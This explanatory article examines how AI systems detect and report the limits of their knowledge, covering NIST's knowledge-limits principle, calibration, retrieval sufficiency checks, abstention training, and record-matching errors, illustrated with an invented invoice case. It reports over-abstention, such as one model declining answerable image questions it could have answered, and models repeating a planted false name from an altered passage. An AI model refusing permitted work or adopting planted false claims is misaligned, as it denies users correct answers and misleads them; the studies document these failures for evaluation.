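# How AI systems should state the limits of what they know, and when they should ask, hold back or hand over

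## What a knowledge limit is

A knowledge limit is a point beyond which an AI system's answer is unreliable, because the case is outside the system's design or because the evidence behind the answer is too weak. Computer scientists, statisticians and psychologists have studied how a system can detect such a limit, how it should describe the limit to a reader, and when it should hold back and leave the decision to a person.

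The term comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes first that an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, second that the people who receive those reasons should be able to understand them, and third that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that the system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when its confidence is high enough.

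Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The output is whatever the system concludes or does: a loan approval, a list of recommended films, the steering of an automated car. The process is the design and workflow behind the output, including the data used in development. The definition is deliberately broad, so even a wrong or unreadable explanation counts as one. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since a system can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer.

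### The apple and the blurred bird

Phillips and colleagues use a system that classifies birds by species to show two ways of reaching a knowledge limit. In the first, a user submits a picture of an apple. An apple is outside the system's domain, so the system should reply that it found no bird and therefore has no answer. In the second, the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species. The system's confidence in its most likely answer falls below an internal threshold, so it could reply that it found a bird but that "the image quality is too low to identify it."

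NIST had published a first version for comment in August 2020 (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*). NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than fifty submissions, several of which criticized this part. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, pointed out that the draft cited no literature for its division into two kinds of limit. Boggs (2020), of the contractor Leidos, thought the blurred bird was the wrong example. He wrote that a blurred picture is a limit of information because the input is too poor for anyone to judge. His example of a true knowledge limit was a sharp picture of a species that the system had never learned. The distinction matters in practice because a better photograph would fix only the blur.

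Hadjimichael (2020), in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, doubted whether the principle was workable. A classifier trained only on birds has no category for anything else, so it "cannot help but find a bird" in the picture of the apple. If a system does give every species a low score, he argued, the user can already see from the scores that the answer is unreliable, and the principle adds nothing. He also thought it odd to list knowledge limits among the properties of an explanation, because the draft in effect required a system to govern its own use.

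His point about the apple is correct for a plain classifier, so the polite reply in NIST's example needs an extra component, such as a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. His point about low scores is weaker, because it holds only if somebody sees the scores and the scores are reliable, and there was already evidence in 2020 that they often were not. Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, took the opposite view and called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles. It noted that research on the problem was older than the name and was spread across several subfields.

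### Staying silent, or answering and saying how sure

According to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), the draft principle let a system operate under its intended conditions "or" with sufficient confidence. Under that wording, a classifier that labelled the apple a cardinal with 99% confidence would have complied. Tsuei (2020), a graduate student who also worked on autonomous systems at Northrop Grumman, asked for "and" instead, especially where safety is at stake. She wrote that machine learning assumes new cases resemble the training cases, and that good performance on other cases may be a coincidence that calls for extra testing. The 2021 text uses "and", so a system must meet both conditions.

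The definition did not include a second request, from Hyatt (2020), who objected that the draft did not allow for a system that answers at low confidence and reports its uncertainty well. His example was an output that gives a 50% chance of A, 25% of B, 5% for each of five other possibilities and under 1% for everything else. This is useful to somebody assessing a risk, even though no single answer is likely. He proposed that a system should stay within its intended conditions and then either answer only when confident enough or supply "a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate for its output." For the blurred bird, he wanted a reply that identified it as a bird with confidence, gave probabilities for a few species based on its colouring, and ruled out others.

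The final definition kept the requirement of sufficient confidence and includes no such alternative. NIST's own reply to the blurred picture identifies a bird but not its species, which is still far less than Hyatt asked for.

The two policies differ first in who decides how much risk is acceptable. If a system stays silent below a confidence threshold, whoever set the threshold has decided for every user. If it answers with a probability, each reader can apply their own threshold. A 50% chance of finding a rare species may be enough for an ecologist choosing where to send a survey team, but it isn't enough for someone keeping a register of confirmed sightings, so no single threshold suits both. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, made a related complaint about the draft. It argued that developers do not know what counts as harm in each setting, so only the organisation that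 operates a system can say when the system's confidence is sufficient.

A confidence threshold works as long as wrong answers mostly score lower than right ones, even if all the scores are inflated. But a probability that people will act on has to be numerically accurate, and they must be able to use it. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2020) doubted that passengers want a self-driving car to announce that it is 65% sure it sees a pedestrian. A prompt to take the wheel because conditions have worsened would be more useful to them.

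Hyatt's proposal relaxed only the condition on confidence. It still required the system to stay within its domain, which is sensible because a set of probabilities over bird species is as useless for identifying an apple as a single species would be.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Most of the 2020 debate assumed classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model writes free text. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions are good. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It never looks up a record. The model usually states a fact correctly if the fact appeared many times in the training text. If the fact appeared once or never, the model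 still writes a fluent sentence, and nothing in the sentence shows that the fact was rare or absent in training.

Token probabilities also do not directly measure truth. Probability can be spread across many tokens because the model lacks the fact, because the question is ambiguous, or just because there are many good ways to word a reply.

Many systems therefore add retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input before it answers. NIST's *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (2025) describes chatbots as an emerging way to retrieve information and access internal knowledge, with language models helping to interpret what the user types. Retrieval lets a reader check an answer against its source. However, the answer then depends on what the search returned, and the model can still fill gaps in the documents with something from its training.

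Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Tsuei gave the standard illustration: a well-calibrated classifier is wrong on exactly 10% of the classifications to which it assigns 90% confidence. She cited a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues in which a modern image classifier was right in only about 60% of the cases that it scored at 90%. The same definition applies to language models, but they are different systems, and "Estimating confidence, and why models guess" covers how well calibrated they are.

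Calibration is limited because it describes a set of answers rather than any single one. If 70% of a company's invoices are payable, a system that answers "70% likely" for every invoice is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the accounts department decide which ones to pay. Good calibration on past cases also doesn't guarantee good calibration on new kinds of cases. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) asked NIST to mention calibration, but also warned that a model with plenty of training data can reproduce human bias with full confidence.

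A system abstains when it withholds an answer or an action, whatever it does instead. A system that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer, so *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends a test set with both answerable questions and unanswerable ones that may lead the model to invent something. A good system declines the unanswerable questions and still answers the rest.

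### One invoice, four gaps

In an invented case, a company uses an AI assistant to check whether it can pay an invoice from a supplier called Tarnbrook Fixings Ltd. The assistant searches the company's files and finds no purchase order for the goods. In the list of approved suppliers it finds a Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd, without the "s", and treats the two as the same firm. Somebody last checked the bank details in that supplier's record 14 months ago. Nothing except the invoice shows that the goods arrived.

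Each of these facts is a gap, that is, a defect in the basis of the answer.

The purchase order is a *missing source*, a document relevant to the question that the assistant doesn't have. It may be in somebody's inbox, or the company may never have placed the order, and the assistant can't tell which from the files it has.

The supplier's identity depends on a *low-confidence match*, an uncertain judgement that two records, names or images refer to the same person or thing. One missing letter may be a typing error, or it may mean that the names belong to two different companies or that a fraudster deliberately chose a name close to the real supplier's.

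The bank details may be a *stale record*, one that was once correct but no longer applies on the date the question is about. They were last checked fourteen months ago, so the assistant has evidence that they were correct then but does not know whether they still are.

An *unsupported inference* is a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, such as concluding from an invoice that the goods arrived. The invoice comes from the supplier, who wants to be paid, and shows only that the supplier claims to have delivered the goods. A delivery note or a warehouse entry would be needed to show that they arrived.

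NIST's two examples fit this case poorly. The apple example doesn't apply because the assistant was designed for invoices, and the blurred bird doesn't apply because the text is legible. The weakness is in the records, which neither example covers. Some of the commenters in 2020 had noticed this omission. Kwan (2020), of San José State University, remarked that the principles dealt with outputs and did not mention explaining inputs. IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional body, wanted a system to be able to explain where its data came from, what the data's limits were, and how relevant and reliable the data was for the task. PwC used invoices as an illustration, describing a chain in which one program turns the PDF into text, a model extracts the figures into a spreadsheet, and another program issues the payment. A person may only supply the invoice and check some results at the end, so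 a gap that the system does not report can easily go unnoticed until the payment has gone out.

A single confidence score can hide all this, because uncertainty about a fact is different from ignorance of whether the system saw the right record. Suppose one digit of the account number is smudged and could be a 3 or an 8. That is uncertainty about a fact; the assistant can name the alternatives and put a probability on each. Now suppose that every digit is clear, but the record belongs to the other Tarnbrook. The assistant can be 99% sure of what the record contains and still send the money to a stranger. In symbols, with "right record" meaning one that belongs to this supplier and is still current:

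P(details correct) = P(correct | right record) × P(right record) + P(correct | wrong record) × P(wrong record)

For bank details the second product is close to zero, since another firm's account or a closed one is almost never the correct one. That leaves the chance of reading the record correctly multiplied by the chance that it was the right record. A score that reflects only the reading leaves out the other factor. Future of Life Institute raised a similar objection to single probabilities in general, which it considered inadequate for the principle because they blend several kinds of uncertainty into one number. The assistant can reread a smudged digit or ask for a cleaner copy, but rereading won't reveal that it has the wrong company's file.

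Faced with the invoice, the assistant has five responses open to it apart from a plain yes or no:

- It can answer with a stated limit, recommending payment and adding that it found no purchase order.
- It can ask for more data, such as the purchase order and a delivery note.
- It can narrow the claim, reporting only that an invoice has arrived from a firm whose name closely resembles an approved supplier's.
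- It can defer the action, holding the payment until somebody has confirmed the bank details with the supplier.
- It can escalate, sending the case to a person who has authority to approve or refuse the payment.

The assistant can combine some of these, for example by holding the payment while it asks for the purchase order. Which it should choose depends on how likely a mistake is and on how much a wrong payment would cost compared with a late one.

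## Missing sources

The assistant in the invoice case has no purchase order, and its search program may never have reported that. Most retrieval systems search by meaning. A program converts every passage in the collection into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, ranks the passages by closeness and always returns the top few, often five, however poorly they match. If the files hold no order to Tarnbrook Fixings, the program returns an order to some other supplier, or last year's Tarnbrook invoice, in the same form as it would return the right document. A web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, as *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out, but a search by meaning has no equivalent.

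A plain text search can return no results. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) illustrates this with five questions that a document did not answer. A system that searched by meaning answered four of them anyway, and one that used plain text search answered none. Five questions are too few to measure anything, and a plain text search for "Fixings" can miss a file that says "Fixing".

The search can also miss an answer that is in the collection. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a test built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. For 700 questions that the collection answered, the search program returned the relevant passage 91% of the time. A model that finds nothing useful in the five passages it receives therefore can't determine whether the document is absent or the search missed it.

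### Relevance and sufficiency

Evidence is sufficient when it contains everything needed to derive the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it while it is working.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his birth year, 1969, so together they are sufficient. If a passage about an award the film won in 2019 replaces the second one, both passages are still about *Parasite*, one still names the director, and the text still contains a year, but nobody could work out the birth year from them.

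The definition lets a system combine facts but not invent the link between them. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a passage says that Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not show where Bob was born. If the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the evidence becomes sufficient. (Passages that settle only a broader category than the question asks for come up in "Asking for more data and narrowing the claim".)

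### How often models answer anyway

Chen and colleagues gave 12 language models 300 questions with passages sufficient to answer them and 300 with insufficient passages. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient ones. All 12 models were small by current standards, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

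The frontier models of late 2026 do much better, though the evidence is thinner. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions look answerable from a passage but aren't. Frontier models answered 8.50% to 11.26% of those questions, while open-weight models (ones anyone can download) without extra training answered 28.88% to 51.06%. There was a trade-off even among the frontier models, as Gemini gave 283 more exactly correct answers than Claude but also answered 138 more of the unanswerable questions.

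*EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about satellite images. For 12 of the questions the evidence was insufficient, and each agent attempted these three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. But Astra's perfect score is partly due to its general tendency to decline. It also abstained in 38.8% of runs on recognition questions, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of those questions on every attempt, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

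Retrieved passages that lack the information needed to answer a question can lead a model to give more wrong answers than it would with no passages. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, summarise experiments they ran with Joren on models from 2024. Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any passages and to 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. The passages may not account for the whole increase, because the higher figure covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short, and those may be harder.

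The models also abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, although part of that drop is welcome, since many of the passages contained the answer.

Thakur and colleagues found the opposite effect. Their test has 300 questions about things added to the game after the collection's cut-off date. Across 27 models, none of them a late-2026 flagship, the average share of questions on which a model admitted that it lacked the answer rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with one search. The two results are compatible because the 2024 models often abstained when they had no passages, so retrieval could only make them abstain less, whereas the models in Thakur's test rarely abstained without passages. A passage that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour may also help a model recognise that copper is missing.

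When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more rounds of searching, the share fell to 46.4%, undoing some of the gain, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

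### Checking the evidence before answering

Chen and colleagues argue that a separate program can judge whether passages answer a question before the model writes anything, because the judgment depends only on the question and the passages. Their program, RINSE, has three components, called readers, one for each way that evidence can fall short.

Sometimes the passages answer only part of the question. For example, they may name the director but not give a birth date. The content reader splits the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the passage that best matches each one. It measures the match by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and by a small model's relevance score. A piece with no good match lowers the overall score.

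Passages can also be on topic but not contain the answer. If the question is instead where Bong was born, the two original passages match most of its words but don't mention any place. The span reader is a small model that picks the phrase most likely to be the answer, or chooses "no answer". Its score is the margin by which the best phrase beats "no answer".

In other cases the facts are spread over several passages, and each looks inadequate alone. The latent reader runs the question and the five most relevant passages together through a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, without generating any text. It then takes the model's internal state after the last word and measures how far that state lies in the direction that separated sufficient from insufficient evidence in training examples.

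RINSE then adds the three results with equal weight:

score = sum over the readers of (raw score − correction for the number of passages − mean) / standard deviation

The correction is there because raw scores rise as passages are added, whether or not the new ones help.

To test RINSE, Chen and colleagues built pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases from the same underlying example and measured how often a method scored the sufficient one higher, where chance is 0.5. They had to choose the pairs carefully because counting shared words was enough to tell some of them apart. On SQuAD 2.0, that method scored 0.993 when the unanswerable question was unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when annotators had written the question about that passage.

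| Method | Average over six datasets | Weakest dataset | Passages from real searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| Self-RAG, the best earlier method | 0.746 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked directly | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.800 |

The comparison with GPT-6 Luna, the frontier model in the test, makes RINSE look somewhat better than it is. Luna replied yes or no, and in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, it gave both halves the same reply, which counted as half a point. RINSE gives a graded score and only had to rank two versions of the same example, which is easier than setting one threshold that works for every question.

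Used as a gate in front of the 12 models, RINSE cut the rate of answering on insufficient evidence from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the rate of answering on sufficient evidence from 86.1% to 78.3%. At that threshold, it stopped about one in five of the unsupported answers and about one in eleven of the supported ones, so most unsupported answers still got through. It took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question.

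Abstaining is also not always best when the evidence is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 were right in 35% to 62% of such cases, because they remembered the answer, filled in a missing step or guessed correctly between two options. When the researchers used both a sufficiency check and the model's own confidence to decide whether it should answer, the share of its answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%. An answer from memory may be useful, but the system should not present it as something the documents show.

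### When a passage supports a wrong answer

A sufficiency check tests whether the passages contain an answer, but that answer may be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduces GRAB-RAG, which tests missing answers and false ones separately. It gives a model the same questions with good passages, with partly degraded ones, with the answer missing, and with a passage altered to support a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a song, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage alone.

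The three models had 3.8, 7 and 8 billion parameters. When explicitly told to abstain if the passages were inadequate, they answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing. With the altered passage, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, and 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct.

Setiawan's models almost always abstained when the answer was missing, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that models of similar size answered most cases with insufficient evidence. The results probably differ because Setiawan removed every supporting passage and made the models fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", while many of Chen's cases kept half of the evidence or used a question written to look answerable.

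The altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so the models were arguably following their instructions. Catching the error requires comparing the passage with something else. Setiawan tried asking each model the same question without passages and having it abstain if the two answers conflicted. That cut answers on altered passages to 13.3%, but also cut the answer rate on good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. A second, independent document would be a better check than a small model's memory, but Setiawan leaves that to future work. Setiawan also did not test frontier models.

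### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to judge the evidence. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRACE* with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They ran several search programs on each training question. In half of the cases they made sure the supporting passage was present, and in the other half they replaced it with distracting passages.

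A response earns a reward of 0.5 for following the required format and another 1 for correctly choosing between quoting evidence and declaring the evidence insufficient. A wrong choice ends the scoring. If the model rightly chose to quote, it earns more the closer its quotation and answer are to the reference versions. ("Unsupported inferences" covers whether a citation really supports a claim.) A model that declares the evidence insufficient may still offer an answer from memory, with a warning, but that answer earns no reward.

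On questions about research papers, training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on cases with insufficient information from 42.23% to 74.90%, but lowered its accuracy on the other cases from 78.83% to 74.25%. Training had the opposite effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. Its correct abstentions fell from 89.22% to 44.61%, while its correct answers rose from 27.36% to 88.85%. Before training, the model had seemed careful mainly because it answered so few questions.

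Chen and colleagues object to trained abstention in general. They argue that if the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, the model learns which questions it knows the answer to, regardless of the passages it is given. They support this with tests on a dataset of invented news, which no model could have memorised. Four methods that judged evidence through a model's generated answer scored 0.503 to 0.520, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. But the four methods used a model without abstention training, so the result supports the objection only indirectly.

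The objection also applies less to GRACE than to methods that reward only the final answer, because GRACE rewards a correct judgement about whether the support is present. Zhao and colleagues tested ARENA, whose reward ignored missing evidence. Its 8-billion-parameter version correctly handled 0.40% of the cases with insufficient evidence on the research papers. The practical objections apply to GRACE too. Developers must repeat the training for each new model, later training can erode its effect, and customers of a closed model usually can't set the training objective. GRACE also needs training questions with the supporting sentences marked.

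Other attempts have mostly reduced one error while increasing another. Thakur and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the Trust-Align method reported missing knowledge in 89.3% of cases, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

### "Not found" and "does not exist"

When a source is missing, a model can also deny that the item in question exists. One Minecraft question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the wiki documented the item only from July 2025, after the collection's cut-off in March. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only other kinds of armour and did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide zero points.

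Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial. It is a factual claim that the model could not check, though it can pass for caution. Such denials made up 32.4% of replies to the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% with one search. Letting a model reason at length before replying did not help. Without retrieval, 8 of the 13 models that offer this option admitted ignorance significantly less often when it was on, and most of the lost admissions became denials. A player who has the armour in front of them will see the mistake, but a program that receives the answer may not.

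Sometimes, though, a failed search really is evidence that something does not exist. How strong it is depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the document exists, judged before the search; the chance *c* that the collection would hold it if it did; and the chance *r* that the search would then find it. After a search that finds nothing:

P(exists | not found) = p(1 − cr) / [p(1 − cr) + (1 − p)]

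Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of invoices like Tarnbrook's have a purchase order. If staff enter 98% of orders in the purchasing system and a search finds 91% of those, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that an order exists from 90% to 49%. An exact lookup that finds 99% of the entered orders would lower it to 21%. But if staff enter only 60% of orders, the 91% search lowers it only to 80%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no order exists. A collection that was once complete may also lack newer entries (see "Stale records").

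### What to tell the reader

A useful statement includes which collections the system searched and when, what it looked for and did not find, and whether absence from those collections is evidence that the thing does not exist. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that produces part of such a statement. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. A checking component records that the search found the first two but nothing on allergic reactions, and the system searches again for words such as "rashes". If that search also failed, the record would show the doctor exactly what was missing. It would still not show that the patient had no reactions, because staff may not write down every one.

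For the invoice, a weak version would be:

> There is no purchase order for this invoice.

This turns a failed search into a claim about the world. "I don't have enough information" would avoid that mistake, but it doesn't tell anyone what to look for. A good version would be:

> I found no purchase order for this invoice. At 10:15 on 4 December I searched the purchasing system and the shared finance folder for the invoice number, the amount and both spellings of the supplier's name. Staff are supposed to enter every order in the purchasing system, so this suggests that nobody placed one in the usual way. An order agreed by email would not appear there, and I can't search staff mailboxes.

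The search program can supply the time, the collections and the search terms from its log, which is safer than having the model reconstruct them. Somebody who knows how the company keeps its records has to supply the last sentence, because the search results don't show how many orders never reach the system.

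## Low-confidence matches

When a search finds a record, the system still has to decide whether it belongs to the right person or company. For example, no single detail is enough to tell whether Tarnbrook Fixings Ltd is the approved supplier Tarnbrook Fixing Ltd, so the system has to combine several weak pieces of evidence. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method for doing this in 1969.

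### Adding up the evidence

The Fellegi–Sunter model compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person or firm. It is below 1 because people mistype things and move house. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people or firms. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the pair's total weight, and a field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

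If m = 0.9 and u = 0.01, agreement is 90 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one and adds about 6.5. Disagreement subtracts about 3.3. The model also allows for partial agreement, such as two names that differ by one letter. With invented figures, the Tarnbrook comparison might look like this:

| Field | Result | Chance in true pairs | Chance in false pairs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
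| Name | one letter different | 5% | 0.005% | +10.0 |
| Town | same | 90% | 3% | +4.9 |
| Phone number | different | 20% | almost 100% | −2.3 |
| Total | | | | +12.6 |

A total of 12.6 means that this combination of results is about 6,000 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one. A match with this total can still be doubtful if the list is long. Suppose it has 6,000 suppliers. Even if the sender is certainly one of them, the odds on any particular entry start at 1 to 5,999, so the evidence raises the probability to only about 50%. If there is just an even chance that the sender is on the list, the probability is about a third.

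The system then compares the total with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person for clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on false links and missed links, this rule sends as few pairs as possible to review.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. A fraudster who copies a supplier's name will probably copy its town too, so the weight for a matching town overstates the evidence it adds. The values of *m* and *u* are also estimates. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) obtains them by expectation maximisation. A program estimates which pairs match, calculates *m* and *u* from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The paper uses the resulting probabilities to rank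 pairs and does not assume that they are calibrated.

### Why a high score can mean a low probability

Face recognition has the same problem with base rates on a larger scale. The software converts each face into a list of numbers, as a search by meaning does with passages, and scores the similarity of two faces by how close their lists are. The score doesn't take into account how many other faces the software compared, or whether the person is in the collection at all.

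Suppose, with invented figures, that police search a collection of 1,000,000 faces. At the chosen score threshold, one comparison in 100,000 between different people produces a false match. There is a 50% chance that the person is in the collection and, if so, a 95% chance that the search finds them. The search then returns about 10 false candidates on average and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 true ones:

share of candidates who are right = 0.475 / (0.475 + 10) ≈ 4.5%

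If the collection held only 1,000 faces, and the software, threshold and chances stayed the same, the expected number of false candidates would fall to 0.01 and the share of correct candidates would rise to about 98%. The scores would look the same in both searches.

The 4.5% is an average over everyone on the list, and the top candidate should be more likely to be right. The true person is on the list in 47.5% of searches and will often have the highest score if the picture is clear, so the top candidate could be right almost half the time at best. In the other 52.5%, every candidate is wrong, and the top one is the stranger, out of a million, who looks most like the suspect.

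### Language models as matchers

A language model can compare two records without anyone estimating *m* and *u*, and it may recognise that two different names refer to one company, but these abilities do not always improve the matching. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,194 pairs of product listings from two shops. The model scored 0.948 on F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, while a rule that counted shared words scored 0.950.

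Asking the model again did not reveal its mistakes, so consistent answers are poor evidence that a match is right. Shrestha asked it about 200 of the pairs five times each, and it gave the same answer every time for 99% of them. Taking a majority vote raised F1 only from 0.969 to 0.974.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on six datasets of record pairs and measured how well calibrated its matching was. They grouped its predictions by confidence and compared each group's scores with the share of pairs that matched. The average gap ranged from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points across the datasets, and the model was slightly overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number chosen on separate data, cut the average gap by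 up to 24%.

These averages are reassuring mainly because most predictions were close to 0 or 1 and most of those were right. The gap in the worst group was between 31 and 93 points, and temperature scaling widened it on three of the six datasets. Those groups probably contained few pairs, but a threshold could easily fall in one of them. True matches also made up 11% to 28% of the test pairs. A model calibrated on that mixture would be far too confident in a search where only one pair in a million is true. (General ways of measuring a model's confidence come up in "Estimating confidence, and why models guess".)

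Both studies compared two records at a time, but a supplier's file grows as invoices arrive, and a system may show the model the whole file. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested the effect of showing more records, using 266 French organisations that had won public contracts. They showed models between one and 16 verified records of an organisation, then a new record that belonged either to it or to one with a similar name. They used the official registration number, which the models didn't see, to determine the right answer.

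When the prompt contained 16 records instead of one, the rate of false matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open-weight models, and from 0.5% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5. The models also accepted many more true matches, so they had mostly become more willing to accept any match. Their ability to rank a true match above a false one improved only slightly, from about 0.70–0.72 to 0.75–0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length doesn't explain the rise in false matches, because repeating one record 16 times lowered the false match rate in five of the six open-weight models.

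One wrong record also made further errors more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from a similarly named organisation, then offered the model another record from that organisation. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it in 55.1% of cases, compared with 30.8% when all four records were correct, and the other five open-weight models also accepted it more often. If somebody files an invoice from the wrong Tarnbrook, the next one is more likely to be misfiled too.

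The growth effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian contract notices, where one record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. In the French data, neither telling the models to look for signs of a different company nor showing them only four records removed the effect. Using a single stricter threshold, set on labelled examples to give the required precision, did work. With this threshold and a full file, five of the six models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as when they were shown only the first record, with no detectable loss of precision.

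### Errors among the accepted cases

A common safeguard is to ask two models and send a case to a person when the models disagree. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) tested this on 2,000 Mastercard payment records in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*. Card payments often carry a garbled shop name, and each model had to pick the right merchant from about 20 candidates or pick none. Experts had already labelled the correct answers.

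The two models were Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B. If both chose the same merchant with enough confidence, the system accepted the match. If neither chose a merchant with enough confidence, it accepted "no match". All other cases went to review.

| Outcome | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted match | 938 | 5 |
| Accepted "no match" | 695 | 46 |
| Sent to review | 367 | not applicable |

The system accepted 1,633 labels, of which about 97% were correct. But in 46 cases both models failed to choose a merchant even though an acceptable one was among the candidates. Because the models agreed, none of these cases reached the review queue. Reviewers would instead have spent their time on 367 cases, and in 358 of those at least one model was already right.

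Stricter confidence requirements can make this worse. A model's choice of merchant counted against a "no match" label only if its confidence met a threshold. When the researchers raised that threshold from 0.80 to 0.86, the system accepted 64 more "no match" labels, and 40 of them were wrong. A low-confidence choice of the right merchant had become a firm statement that no merchant matched, much as a failed search can turn into a claim that a document does not exist. Lowering the threshold to zero did not correct the 46 errors, because in 43 of them both models had explicitly chosen nothing.

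Adding more models would have helped only partly. GPT OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 22 of the 46 cases between them, but nobody has tested a rule for when to trust them over the first two models. Huang and colleagues recommend checking the disagreements and a sample of the accepted labels, especially the "no match" ones.

### Choosing which pairs to check

A sample has to be large enough to be informative and include the cases where errors are likely. Lam and colleagues designed a method for choosing such a sample and tested it on 50,000 historical records of people, which produced about 478,000 pairs to compare.

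They first sort the pairs into ten bands by estimated match probability. Within each band, they group pairs by which fields agree, because a pair that differs only in postcode may fail for different reasons from one that differs only in date of birth. They also group pairs by ambiguity, which depends on whether a record is likely to have a match and on how many candidates remain plausible. The measure of plausible candidates is close to 1 when one candidate is much more likely than the others and equals 2 when two are equally likely. Finally, they can group pairs by demographic group to check whether a high score is equally reliable for, say, men and women.

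Reviewers then check a random sample from each group. The number needed is

n = z²p(1 − p)N / [z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1)]

where *N* is the number of pairs in the group, *p* is the expected match rate, *w* is the acceptable margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The same formula works for an error rate. For the 695 accepted "no match" labels in the Mastercard test, an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of 3 percentage points would require checking 158 labels. At the true rate of 6.6%, a sample that size would contain about ten of the 46 errors.

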